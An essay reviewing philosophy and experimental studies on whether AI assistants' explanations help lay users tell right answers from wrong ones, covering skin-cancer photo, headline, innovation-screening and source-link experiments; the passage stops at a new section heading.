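# AI explanations that lay users cannot check, and what makes them worth trusting

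## How a layperson can judge an answer they cannot check

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude usually give reasons along with their answers. Those reasons are the assistant's explanation, whether or not they describe how it reached the answer. Many of the people who ask about medicine or law are lay users, who lack the training to judge whether an answer is right and generally cannot test the reasons either. So it matters whether explanations help lay users tell right answers from wrong ones, or only make every answer more persuasive.

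Suppose a woman feels her heart skip a beat several times in an evening and asks an assistant whether to worry. The assistant replies that she probably has premature ventricular contractions, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. It explains that the heart pauses after an early beat and fills with more blood than usual, so she feels the next, stronger beat as a thump. It adds that such beats are usually harmless in someone whose heart is otherwise healthy. She can confirm the pause and the thump, but she cannot tell whether more dangerous rhythms feel the same, whether her heart is otherwise healthy, or whether she is an exception. A wrong answer might have come with an equally plausible explanation.

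### How many people ask, and how far they trust the replies

In June 2026, 51% of US adults were using AI chatbots (Pew Research Center, 2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), based on the same survey of 3,488 people, reports that 34% use chatbots for health and a quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms. Of the health users, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% called it somewhat helpful. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, found in its *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026) that 29% use AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

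*What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, recent work by the UK law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, found that 16.3% of 1,428 people with a legal dispute in the previous two years had asked a chatbot about it. One of them was facing a bailiff over council tax on a property they had left months before, and wanted a script for the phone call. Only 6% of these users used only a chatbot, and on average they used 3.7 sources of help. But they were less likely than other people with disputes to have gone to a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%).

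Estimates of how much people trust LLM answers depend on how one measures trust. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 69.0% trusted LLMs at least somewhat on legal matters and 66.9% on health. Fewer than one in five trusted them "very much" on either, and respondents trusted experts and online search more. These figures probably overstate trust in the country as a whole, because the respondents came from an online panel, 92.7% of them had used an LLM, and regular users were much more trusting than everyone else.

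In *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026) asked Americans who get health information from chatbots how accurate it is: 18% said extremely or very accurate, 58% somewhat, and 23% not too or not at all. For doctors and other providers, 65% said extremely or very accurate. Yet in a KFF poll, 56% of adults felt confident that they could tell true from false health information when it comes from AI, as did 69% of monthly users. These figures measure confidence and don't show whether people can actually tell the difference.

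### Believing without the evidence

People believed experts without checking them long before AI assistants existed, and philosophers have asked what makes that reasonable. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) starts from a list of things he believed without having the evidence, including that his irregular heartbeat was premature ventricular contraction. He then describes a person A who has evidence for a claim, and a person B who has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. Hardwig argues that B then has good reasons to believe the claim too. These reasons are unusual because they concern A's competence and inquiries, and learning about A doesn't strengthen the case for the claim itself.

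A layperson may believe an expert without having done the inquiry, being capable of doing it, or being able to weigh or perhaps even follow the expert's evidence. Hardwig thinks the belief is still rational, mainly because requiring people to have their own evidence would make nearly everyone irrational, and more so as knowledge grew. In a complex society, people collectively know far more that bears on anyone's beliefs than one person could learn. He also doubts that laypeople should read up and decide for themselves, because that replaces a trained judgement with a crude one. He concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". Scientists rely on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

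A layperson may still rationally refuse to defer to an expert they suspect of having a stake in the outcome, lying, or covering for colleagues. Hardwig notes that such suspicions matter more for laypeople than for the expert's peers, who can test the argument. When experts disagree, a layperson who cannot rank them should suspend belief or admit that their choice of whom to believe has no rational basis.

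This account depends on B's reasons for trusting A. With a doctor, those reasons might be a licence, a referral or years of practice. With an assistant, it is less clear what they would be, or even whether an LLM "has reasons" in Hardwig's sense, since his expert has carried out a long and systematic inquiry. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) apply Hardwig's idea to AI and set that question aside. They hold that a system need not understand the truth so long as it reliably tracks it, and that trust should rest on demonstrated competence and on claims that others can try to refute. That seems right as far as it goes, but the woman with the skipped beats still needs a sign of reliability that she can recognise.

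### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons to think one expert is better placed than another. He therefore thought Hardwig was too quick to call a layperson's trust blind. For a novice facing two experts who disagree, Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals of the experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

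An assistant supplies plenty of arguments. Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into exoteric ones, which a novice can check, and esoteric ones, which take training to check. In the heartbeat reply, the statements about the pause and the thump are exoteric. The claim that such beats are harmless in a healthy heart is esoteric, and so is the inference from the sensation to the diagnosis. An argument whose main premises are esoteric can rarely justify its conclusion to a novice directly.

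A debate between experts may help a layperson judge them indirectly. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the layperson can infer that the first knows more, even without being able to judge any of the rebuttals. This requires an opponent, but an AI assistant's reply normally argues for only one answer. A two-sided explanation, which gives arguments for and against the AI's answer, is closer to a debate, although the same system may write both sides. Goldman also warns against reading much into quick, smooth delivery, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce without expertise. This warning applies even more to LLMs, which write fluently on almost any subject.

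A second assistant's agreement may be only weak evidence that the first assistant is right. On Goldman's analysis, agreement counts as evidence only if the second source is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. Goldman calls a source that is equally likely to agree in both cases a "non-discriminating reflector", and its agreement adds nothing. In the extreme case, a guru's thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Whether or not Coady is right, a user would want to know how often the second assistant catches the first one's mistakes, because two systems that learned from much the same text may share many of them.

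Goldman treats credentials as an indirect form of expert agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered the field's methods. Pasquini and colleagues found that 75% of Americans think it is highly important that their sources of health information have medical training, and 73% that they are open about conflicts of interest. An AI assistant's reply usually comes with neither medical credentials nor a disclosure of conflicts. The closest equivalent to a credential is a published test score, but users have to look it up elsewhere, and it describes the model's average performance.

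On experts' interests, Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, says one attraction of AI is that it works without the social and economic pressures on human experts. But the companies that build assistants do face such pressures, and a user cannot tell from a reply about heartbeats whether they shaped it.

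Goldman considers track record perhaps the best evidence of all, and a novice can use it without becoming an expert. Some claims that only experts can assess now can be checked by anyone later. Ordinary people cannot work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Someone who keeps making such predictions correctly must have some special knowledge, even if nobody else can say what it is. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work.

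People build up this sort of record with simple machines without trying. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a washing machine that predicts when it will finish. The owner compares the prediction with the clock and soon learns how far to believe it. The paper argues that visible step-by-step reasoning from a chatbot encourages people to defer to it instead. People can seldom check medical and legal answers as clearly as the washing machine's prediction. Skipped heartbeats may fade whether or not the diagnosis was right, and a tenant who gives up a good claim on bad advice may never find out. This makes it hard to interpret Pasquini and colleagues' finding that 45% of frequent users rate chatbot health information as highly accurate, against 13% of occasional users. Frequent users may have seen the answers borne out, or they may have kept coming back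 because they believed the answers from the start.

Researchers can build a track record for the user by testing an assistant on questions with known answers, but this only shows how reliable it is on average. As *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out, a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in a specific case. The paper draws on the philosopher Edward Craig, for whom a good informant must be competent and must also show some sign of competence that the inquirer can detect. Lange adds that AI systems lack the signs of failure that human experts show, such as hesitation and self-doubt, though he has in mind systems that give a verdict with few or no reasons. Assistants have the opposite problem, since they give plenty of reasons whether or not the answer is right.

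The reply itself reliably contains only one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, arguments, which are the hardest for a novice to use. Some philosophers think a person already needs expertise to use any of the five well. Whether an explanation can still work as Craig's detectable sign depends partly on arithmetic.

### Reliance, discrimination and calibration

Reliance means adopting the AI's answer as one's own, and overreliance means adopting it when it is wrong. Discrimination is how much more often people accept right answers than wrong ones. Someone who accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones has a discrimination of 30 percentage points. Someone who accepts every answer or rejects every answer has a discrimination of zero.

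An assistant is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Good calibration alone does not help a user pick out errors. For example, an assistant that is right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it attached "80% sure" to every answer, but its user could not tell which fifth of the answers to doubt.

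In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants estimated how accurate LLM answers to exam-style questions were, then rated their own knowledge of each topic. With GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, people who thought they knew a topic well were not significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who did not (0.600 against 0.579, where 0.5 is guessing). Their estimates were no better calibrated either. This is some reason to discount the confidence that KFF recorded, though feeling knowledgeable about a topic is not quite the same as feeling able to spot a false answer.

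A faithful explanation accurately describes how the AI reached its answer. Faithfulness is separate from truth. The physiology in the heartbeat reply could be correct even if the assistant had answered "harmless" because the question's wording invited reassurance. The explanation would then be medically accurate but unfaithful. An assistant can also faithfully describe bad reasoning. One reason to want faithfulness is that a cardiologist might then catch the mistake, but a lay user usually cannot.

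### When a convincing answer is evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the value of a convincing explanation exactly. Let p be the AI's accuracy, c the share of right answers that sound convincing, and w the share of wrong answers that do. Then:

chance that a convincing answer is right = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × w)

Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 80% are right, and that 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones sound convincing. Then 760 of the 800 right answers and 170 of the 200 wrong ones sound convincing. A convincing answer therefore has a 760 in 930 chance of being right, or about 82%. That is only two percentage points higher than the 80% the user could have assumed before reading the explanation.

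If instead only 30% of the wrong answers sound convincing, there are 60 convincing wrong answers to 760 convincing right ones, and a convincing answer is right 93% of the time. This improvement comes entirely from the wrong answers becoming less convincing. If right and wrong answers convince equally often, c and w cancel, and the chance that a convincing answer is right returns to 80%, however good the explanations are. Goldman's point about the guru's followers applies to explanations too.

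What the user finally gets out of the exchange depends on what they accept and reject. On yes/no questions, rejecting a wrong answer means arriving at the right one, so:

user's accuracy = p × (acceptance of right answers) + (1 − p) × (rejection of wrong answers)

The table applies both formulas to a user who accepts every convincing answer and rejects the rest, when the AI is right 80% of the time.

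| Right answers that convince | Wrong answers that convince | Convincing answers that are right | Unconvincing answers that are right | User's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% | 77% |
| 95% | 85% | 82% | 57% | 79% |
| 95% | 30% | 93% | 22% | 90% |

A user who accepted every answer would score 80%. In the middle row, the explanations carry some information, but a user who acts on it does slightly worse than one who never reads them. This is because even the unconvincing answers there are right more often than not, so rejecting them is a mistake. When an AI is right 80% of the time, rejecting some answers beats accepting them all only if the user is more than four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The required ratio rises with the AI's accuracy, and at 95% it must exceed nineteen.

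Philosophers call a version of this the track-record argument: if a source reliably outperforms you, mixing your own judgement into its verdicts tends to make you less accurate. Lange takes the argument seriously but rejects the conclusion that an AI's verdict should replace the user's own reasons altogether. He thinks users should defer by default to an AI with a well-established advantage, but hold back when the question is outside the field where the AI has a proven record, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user knows something the AI plausibly did not take into account. Lay users can at least apply the last condition. If the woman with the skipped beats fainted last week and left that out of her question, she has good reason to doubt the answer, even if she knows no cardiology.

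The accuracy formula assumes yes/no questions, but few medical or legal questions are yes/no, and rejecting a wrong diagnosis does not supply the right one. The formula also counts every error equally, although an unnecessary trip to the doctor does far less harm than a missed heart condition. Users don't know p or w for the kind of question they are asking, but researchers can estimate both by showing people a mix of right and wrong AI answers, with and without explanations, and counting how many of each they accept.

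Explanations can raise people's accuracy without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, because they can make people accept more of both. Suppose people accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones without explanations, and 90% and 70% with them. If the AI is right 80% of the time, their accuracy rises from 72% to 78%. Their discrimination, the gap between the two acceptance rates, is still 20 points, and their overreliance has grown. The whole gain comes from deferring more often to an AI that is usually right. If the AI were right only 40% of the time, the same explanations would lower their accuracy from 56% to 54%.

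## Skin-cancer photographs: explanations that helped and misled

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people with no medical background to judge 12 photographs each as melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An AI advised them and gave the right answer for ten of the 12. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The journal version's main figures, as given in Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), match those in the preprint.

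### How the experiment worked

Participants first learned the ABCDE rule, a checklist for suspicious moles that includes asymmetry, irregular borders, mixed colours and a diameter larger than a pencil eraser's. They then judged each photograph twice, once with the AI's help and once without. Half the photographs showed melanomas, and half showed dark skin. The predictions were the model's own, but the researchers chose each person's photographs so that two of the 12 predictions were wrong, close to the model's usual error rate.

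All participants saw the AI's prediction at some point, and they were randomly assigned to groups that got different information with it. One group got only a confidence level. The other groups got a heat map marking the areas that contributed most to the prediction, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a short text written by a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that assistants are built on.

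GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote that text. The diagnosis came from a separate image classifier, and the researchers gave it to GPT-4V with instructions to explain it to a layperson in a few bullet points. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's workings, so its explanations could match the classifier's actual reasons only by luck. When the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V produced reasons for the wrong diagnosis. An assistant that answers and explains in one reply works differently, though it can also defend a mistake.

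In one case the classifier called an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma. The text supported this with the statement that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A layperson can see in the photograph that the mole is lopsided, so the statement is what Goldman calls exoteric, meaning that a novice can check it. Checking it would have made the wrong diagnosis more convincing, because knowing how lopsided a harmless mole can be takes training. Xu and colleagues say the texts rarely described features that were not there, and more often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to make out.

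### What the explanations did to accuracy

People judged 69.7% of the photographs correctly without help and 75.8% with the AI. Someone who always copied the AI would have scored 83.3%. The table shows how much each kind of support changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people's unaided answers.

| Support | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
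| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With LLM text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with confidence alone, LLM text added 4.8 points to the gain from right advice and 6.5 points to the loss from wrong advice. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own, nor is the difference in overall accuracy. Combined, the two effects significantly widened the gap between how people did with right and wrong advice, by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6). This is reasonable evidence that the text made people follow the AI more, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

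By a rough estimate from the table, the LLM text did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. The estimate relies on there being only two possible answers, and it assumes that people's unaided accuracy was about 70% both on the photographs the AI got right and on those it got wrong. Before seeing any advice, they would then have agreed with 70% of its right predictions and 30% of its wrong ones, a gap of 40 points. The gap falls to 34 points with confidence alone and to about 32 with LLM text.

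People were still more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right. On the same assumption, LLM text led a net 45% of people who had disagreed with the AI to switch to its answer when it was right, and 30% when it was wrong. With confidence alone, the figures are 29% and 21%. The text made people more willing to change their minds, but only slightly more selective about when to do so.

Nearly all of the improvement was in judging harmless moles. Across all four kinds of support, accuracy on these rose by 11.1 points, while accuracy on melanomas rose by a statistically insignificant 0.5. The AI prevented some false alarms, which is useful, but did little to help people spot cancer.

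### How accurate the AI must be for the text to pay off

Whether LLM text is better than a bare prediction depends on how often the AI is right. Call that share a. The text gains 4.8 points over confidence alone whenever the AI is right and loses 6.5 whenever it is wrong, so it comes out ahead when:

4.8 × a > 6.5 × (1 − a), which means a > 6.5 ÷ 11.3, or about 58%

The next table applies the measured effects to AIs of different accuracy. Each figure is the change in percentage points from having no AI.

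| AI is right | Confidence alone | LLM text |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 |
| 58% | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| 70% | +1.6 | +3.1 |
| 83% | +4.7 | +7.6 |
| 95% | +7.4 | +11.7 |

At the break-even point, both kinds of advice leave people slightly worse off than no advice. LLM text starts to help at about 61% and confidence alone at about 63%. So on these figures, any AI accurate enough to be worth asking is also accurate enough for the text to raise average accuracy. That is a real point in favour of explanations, whatever they do to discrimination. (Whether a lay user should simply defer to such an AI is a separate question.)

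The calculation assumes that the effects stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes, which is doubtful because people who keep seeing bad advice may start to ignore it. The study's statistical model, which adjusts for age, gender and other differences between the groups, estimates the two effects at 5.1 and 6.2 points, which moves the break-even to 55%. The uncertainty around each estimate is wide enough to move the break-even much further. The calculation also gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm.

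An average can also hide the cases where the text does harm. The classifier did well when the signs of disease were subtle and badly when a photograph had atypical or unexpected features. An AI that is right 83% of the time overall might be right well below 58% of the time on strange-looking moles. Someone with such a mole has no way of knowing this, and the text would be as fluent as it is when the AI is right.

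### Weak explanations and early advice

Three dermatologists scored the heat maps, similar photographs and LLM texts for correctness and informativeness, and the researchers sorted them into high and low quality. When the AI was right and the explanation was good, the type of explanation made no significant difference. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, LLM text still persuaded people, who gained about 12 points more from it than from heat maps and 9 points more than from similar photographs. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's own account of the study, by Zewe, adds that lay participants found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

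When the AI was wrong, people lost 12 points more with LLM text than with heat maps, even if the dermatologists had rated the explanation highly. A text can describe a mole well and still support the wrong conclusion. But the researchers did not assign explanation quality at random, so the photographs with poor explanations may differ in other ways from those with good ones.

When the AI was wrong, LLM text also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy, so they could not rely on how certain they felt to judge whether they were right.

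Half the participants saw the AI's view before answering, and the other half answered first. After both rounds the two groups were equally accurate. Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, those who got a photograph right only when the AI did. Their share was 8.4 points higher on average in the group that saw the AI's view first, but the difference was not significant once the researchers controlled for other factors.

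Deferential participants had scored lower without help, at 65.8% against 72.5% for everyone else. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but part of the gap comes from how they define deference. Their definition rests on the two photographs the AI got wrong, so someone who would have misjudged both without advice still counts as deferential, and such a person would tend to have a lower unaided score.

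### Doctors given the same kinds of help

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming skin diseases from photographs. The doctors could type up to three diagnoses. Without help, their first guess was correct 11.5% of the time. An AI that was right about 79% of the time raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points. LLM text helped least, adding 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the AI's prediction and confidence alone, but the difference was not significant.

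Wrong advice barely changed the doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that medical knowledge protects against bad explanations. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's own department, Columbia DBMI, Xu says that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence.

The doctors' results are weaker support for this than they look, because doctors who were right 11.5% of the time had very little accuracy to lose. If a doctor swapped one wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong diagnosis, the accuracy figures would not show it. A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is more persuasive. The share who were deferential was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors, and in both groups deference was less common in those who knew more about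 skin disease.

The share of doctors who were deferential also rose when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. The increase was largest with LLM text, at 19 percentage points. But LLM text also brought doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy, whereas it did the opposite for lay people when the AI was wrong.

Specialists may benefit more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. But 20 did worse with the explanations, while 34 did better and 22 did not change.

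### Reasons for believing false headlines

The AI's mistakes in the mole study were not deliberate, but Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) intentionally generated misleading explanations for *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They gave GPT-3, a much older model, true and false news headlines and had it complete the sentence "This is true because..." or "This is false because...". They called an explanation honest if the sentence matched the facts and deceptive if it didn't. The final set had 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. A parallel version used trivia statements, but the main results are about headlines.

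The main analysis covers 589 Americans, who each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw the AI's feedback and could revise their ratings. Some saw only a true-or-false label, while others also saw reasons. Everyone got a mix of honest and deceptive feedback.

The researchers estimate that a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding deceptive reasons raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72, in each case slightly less than half the label's effect. In the mole study, too, a prediction alone misled people and the text made matters worse.

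Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations moved people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that novelty or emotional content might be responsible, as with fake news. The limits of the rating scale may also explain the difference. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point when an honest explanation confirms it, but down three when a deceptive one contradicts it. Danry and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their finding that adding reasons to a wrong label makes it more persuasive.

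Some deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning their reasons would not have supported the conclusion even if true. For false headlines, belief ratings were 0.35 points lower with invalid deceptive explanations than with valid ones, so people seem to have noticed the faulty logic at least some of the time. For true headlines that the AI called false, validity made no significant difference.

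This is one of the few signs in these experiments that lay people can use the content of an explanation to resist a wrong answer. It suggests they can sometimes catch a bad inference in a field they know little about. That ability would not have helped much with the lopsided mole, where the reasons did point towards melanoma and the error was in how much weight they were given.

Doing better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind did not protect people from deceptive explanations either. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more when a deceptive explanation came with them. This is another reason to doubt people who feel sure they can spot false information from an AI, though this study, too, relied only on people's ratings of their own knowledge.

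### Choosing between innovation proposals

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied a task that depends more on judgement than assessing moles or headlines, which have right answers. In the study, 228 people screened 48 of the proposals submitted to a 2024 health equity challenge run by MIT Solve, which holds competitions for social innovations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of these evaluators were experts and 156 were not. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

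Across 3,002 decisions, Lane and colleagues found that the reasons made people rely more on the AI but did not strengthen their own judgement. In a later version of the paper, described in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), recommendations alone improved decisions. Adding reasons made evaluators follow the AI more without improving their decisions further. They became especially likely to follow advice to reject, and turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. They also made fewer of what the paper calls productive overrides, in which a person rightly goes against a flawed recommendation. The paper attributes this to "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

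These results imply that the extra compliance was mostly with wrong recommendations. If the recommendations were good enough to improve decisions, following them more often should otherwise have improved decisions further. The mole study showed a milder version of this pattern. The text increased the loss from bad advice more than the gain from good advice, but the AI was right often enough that the text still helped on average.

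"Wrong" here means only that the expert panel disagreed, which is a weaker standard than in the mole study. The task may also partly explain the lopsided effect on rejections. The researchers had GPT-4 name the criteria that a failing proposal did not meet, and a specific fault is probably harder to dismiss than general praise.

### Why reasons persuade

One proposed cause is the mere presence of reasons. Danry and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Langer and others, in which people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even a trivial one. Another proposed cause is fluency. Xu and colleagues point out that people have to interpret a heat map and carefully compare similar photographs, whereas a paragraph gives them a complete account. They also think a phrase such as "irregular border" changes what people see when they look back at an ambiguous photograph.

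Technical vocabulary may make a false claim sound expert. Danry and colleagues imagine an assistant blaming vaccine production for climate change because of "lyophilization and chromatography". A reader could confirm that these are real processes that manufacturers use, but there is no evidence that they cause significant emissions. Length may also mislead, because a longer answer may look as if more work went into it.

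Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, partly separated these causes. They asked 320 people to predict from short profiles whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned more than a certain income. All participants saw a prediction by GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, while the others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The three styles were similar in length and reading level.

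Persuasive wording was probably not the main cause, because people did not follow the AI most when the wording was strongest. Only the neutral explanations raised reliance significantly above the level for predictions alone. The persuasive ones came close, and the extreme ones had less effect, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language off-putting. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups, although Marusich and colleagues had expected it to fall as persuasion increased. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on predictions that were wrong.

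The explanations increased reliance even though participants learned after each of twenty answers whether they had been right, and so could keep track of how often the AI was right. It might take more than twenty rounds to learn when to doubt a prediction.

Explanations don't seem to need persuasive wording or jargon to sway people. The mole texts were short, plain lists based on a checklist that participants had just learned, yet they had the largest effect of the four kinds of support. Length can't explain why deceptive explanations moved people more than honest ones in the headline study, because the two sets had similar word counts and reading levels. But length may partly explain why explanations persuade more than bare labels, since adding reasons also adds words. None of the four experiments included a text of the same length without reasons, such as a plain description of the mole,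 so their results don't separate the effect of reasons from the effect of more text.

The presence of reasons alone can't fully explain why people were misled either, because people believed false headlines less when the reasons did not support the conclusion. Trust in AI also seems insufficient as an explanation. Participants who trusted AI more were more easily misled by a label without reasons, but trust did not significantly increase the additional effect of the reasons.

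Some of the harm in the mole study may also have come from how one-sided and confident the explanations were. Xu and colleagues instructed GPT-4V to list only features it was certain of and nothing else, and they acknowledge that this may have made the texts sound more confident. Participants never read an explanation that included a feature suggesting the opposite diagnosis or a warning that the photograph was hard to judge. Explanations that gave reasons for doubt might have had a different effect.

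## Quiz questions: explanations compared with source links

Many assistants now attach links to web pages, so a lay user can compare an answer with something the assistant did not write. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of explanations and links. Links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones more than explanations did, although most people never opened a link.

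### How the experiment worked

The 308 participants, all US adults, each answered eight hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a reply from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared these replies with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, so that they could control what each reply contained.

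Half of Theta's answers were right. Each answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three clickable links, both or neither. With right and wrong answers counted separately, this made eight combinations, and each participant saw each combination once. Participants never learned whether their own answers were correct, and the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

The researchers got the explanations by telling ChatGPT which answer was correct and asking it why. For half the replies, the answer they gave it was wrong. As in the mole study, the AI was therefore defending an answer it was given, though Kim and colleagues say the replies resembled what ChatGPT writes when it is given only the question.

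The choice of questions affects how to interpret the results. Kim and colleagues wrote 32 two-option questions from two National Geographic Kids books of odd facts, tried them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half got right, which is worse than random guessing.

### Which answers people accepted

People count as accepting an answer if their final answer matches Theta's, so the figures include people who would have given that answer anyway. The last column gives discrimination in percentage points.

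| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

In the first row, people accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones. This is because the researchers picked questions where most people already leaned towards the wrong answer, which made Theta's wrong answers sound more plausible than its right ones.

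Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. This is better than the mole study would suggest, since explanations on their own helped people somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones. I would not read much into it, because Kim and colleagues don't report a significant difference between the two increases. Acceptance of wrong answers also started at 78%, which left less room for it to rise. The advantage disappears when links are already present, since adding an explanation to them raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong ones by 8.7.

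Source links raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points, which is not significant on its own, and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points. The difference between those two effects is significant. Of everything tested in the main experiment, only links made people accept fewer wrong answers.

People's final answers were correct 44.5% of the time when Theta gave only an answer, 47.7% when it added an explanation, 52.6% when it added links and 51.5% when it added both. Theta was wrong half the time, so someone who always copied it would have scored 50%. The averages depend on that error rate, and the ranking changes for an AI that is usually right.

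### How many people opened the links

Participants opened at least one link in 28% of cases when the reply had only links. When it also had an explanation, they did so in 25% of cases if the answer was right and 22% if it was wrong. The explanation may have made checking seem less necessary, but the difference was only marginally significant. Link use varied much more from person to person. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one on all four questions that offered them.

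Kim and colleagues compared the accuracy of people who opened links and people who did not. The next table shows their figures converted into acceptance rates, pooling replies with and without explanations.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links offered | 72.7% | 80.5% | −7.8 |
| Links offered, none opened | 74.8% | 75.8% | −1.0 |
| At least one link opened | 81.7% | 63.0% | +18.7 |

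People who opened a link accounted for nearly all the success in telling right answers from wrong ones. But people chose whether to click, so the links may not fully explain this. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, or clicked because they already doubted the answer.

People who opened a link still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Poor sources are not an obvious explanation, because Kim and colleagues checked them and found that all were real and relevant to the question, and that they tended to be accurate. People spent about two minutes on a question when they clicked a link, so some may have skimmed a long page without finding the fact they needed.

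Links also made people more confident in their final answers, whether Theta was right or wrong. On a seven-point scale, average confidence rose from 4.55 to 5.50 when Theta was right and from 4.92 to 5.43 when it was wrong. Confidence was highest, at 5.61, when a wrong answer came with both links and an explanation. People who saw these answers were also the least likely to want to ask a follow-up question, at 26%, compared with 65% of those who saw a wrong answer alone. This is worrying because many assistants now give replies with an explanation and a few links.

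In written comments, 29 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer because it cited nothing, and 45 said they had done so because the linked pages contradicted it. The second reason is much better, since an assistant can attach links to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

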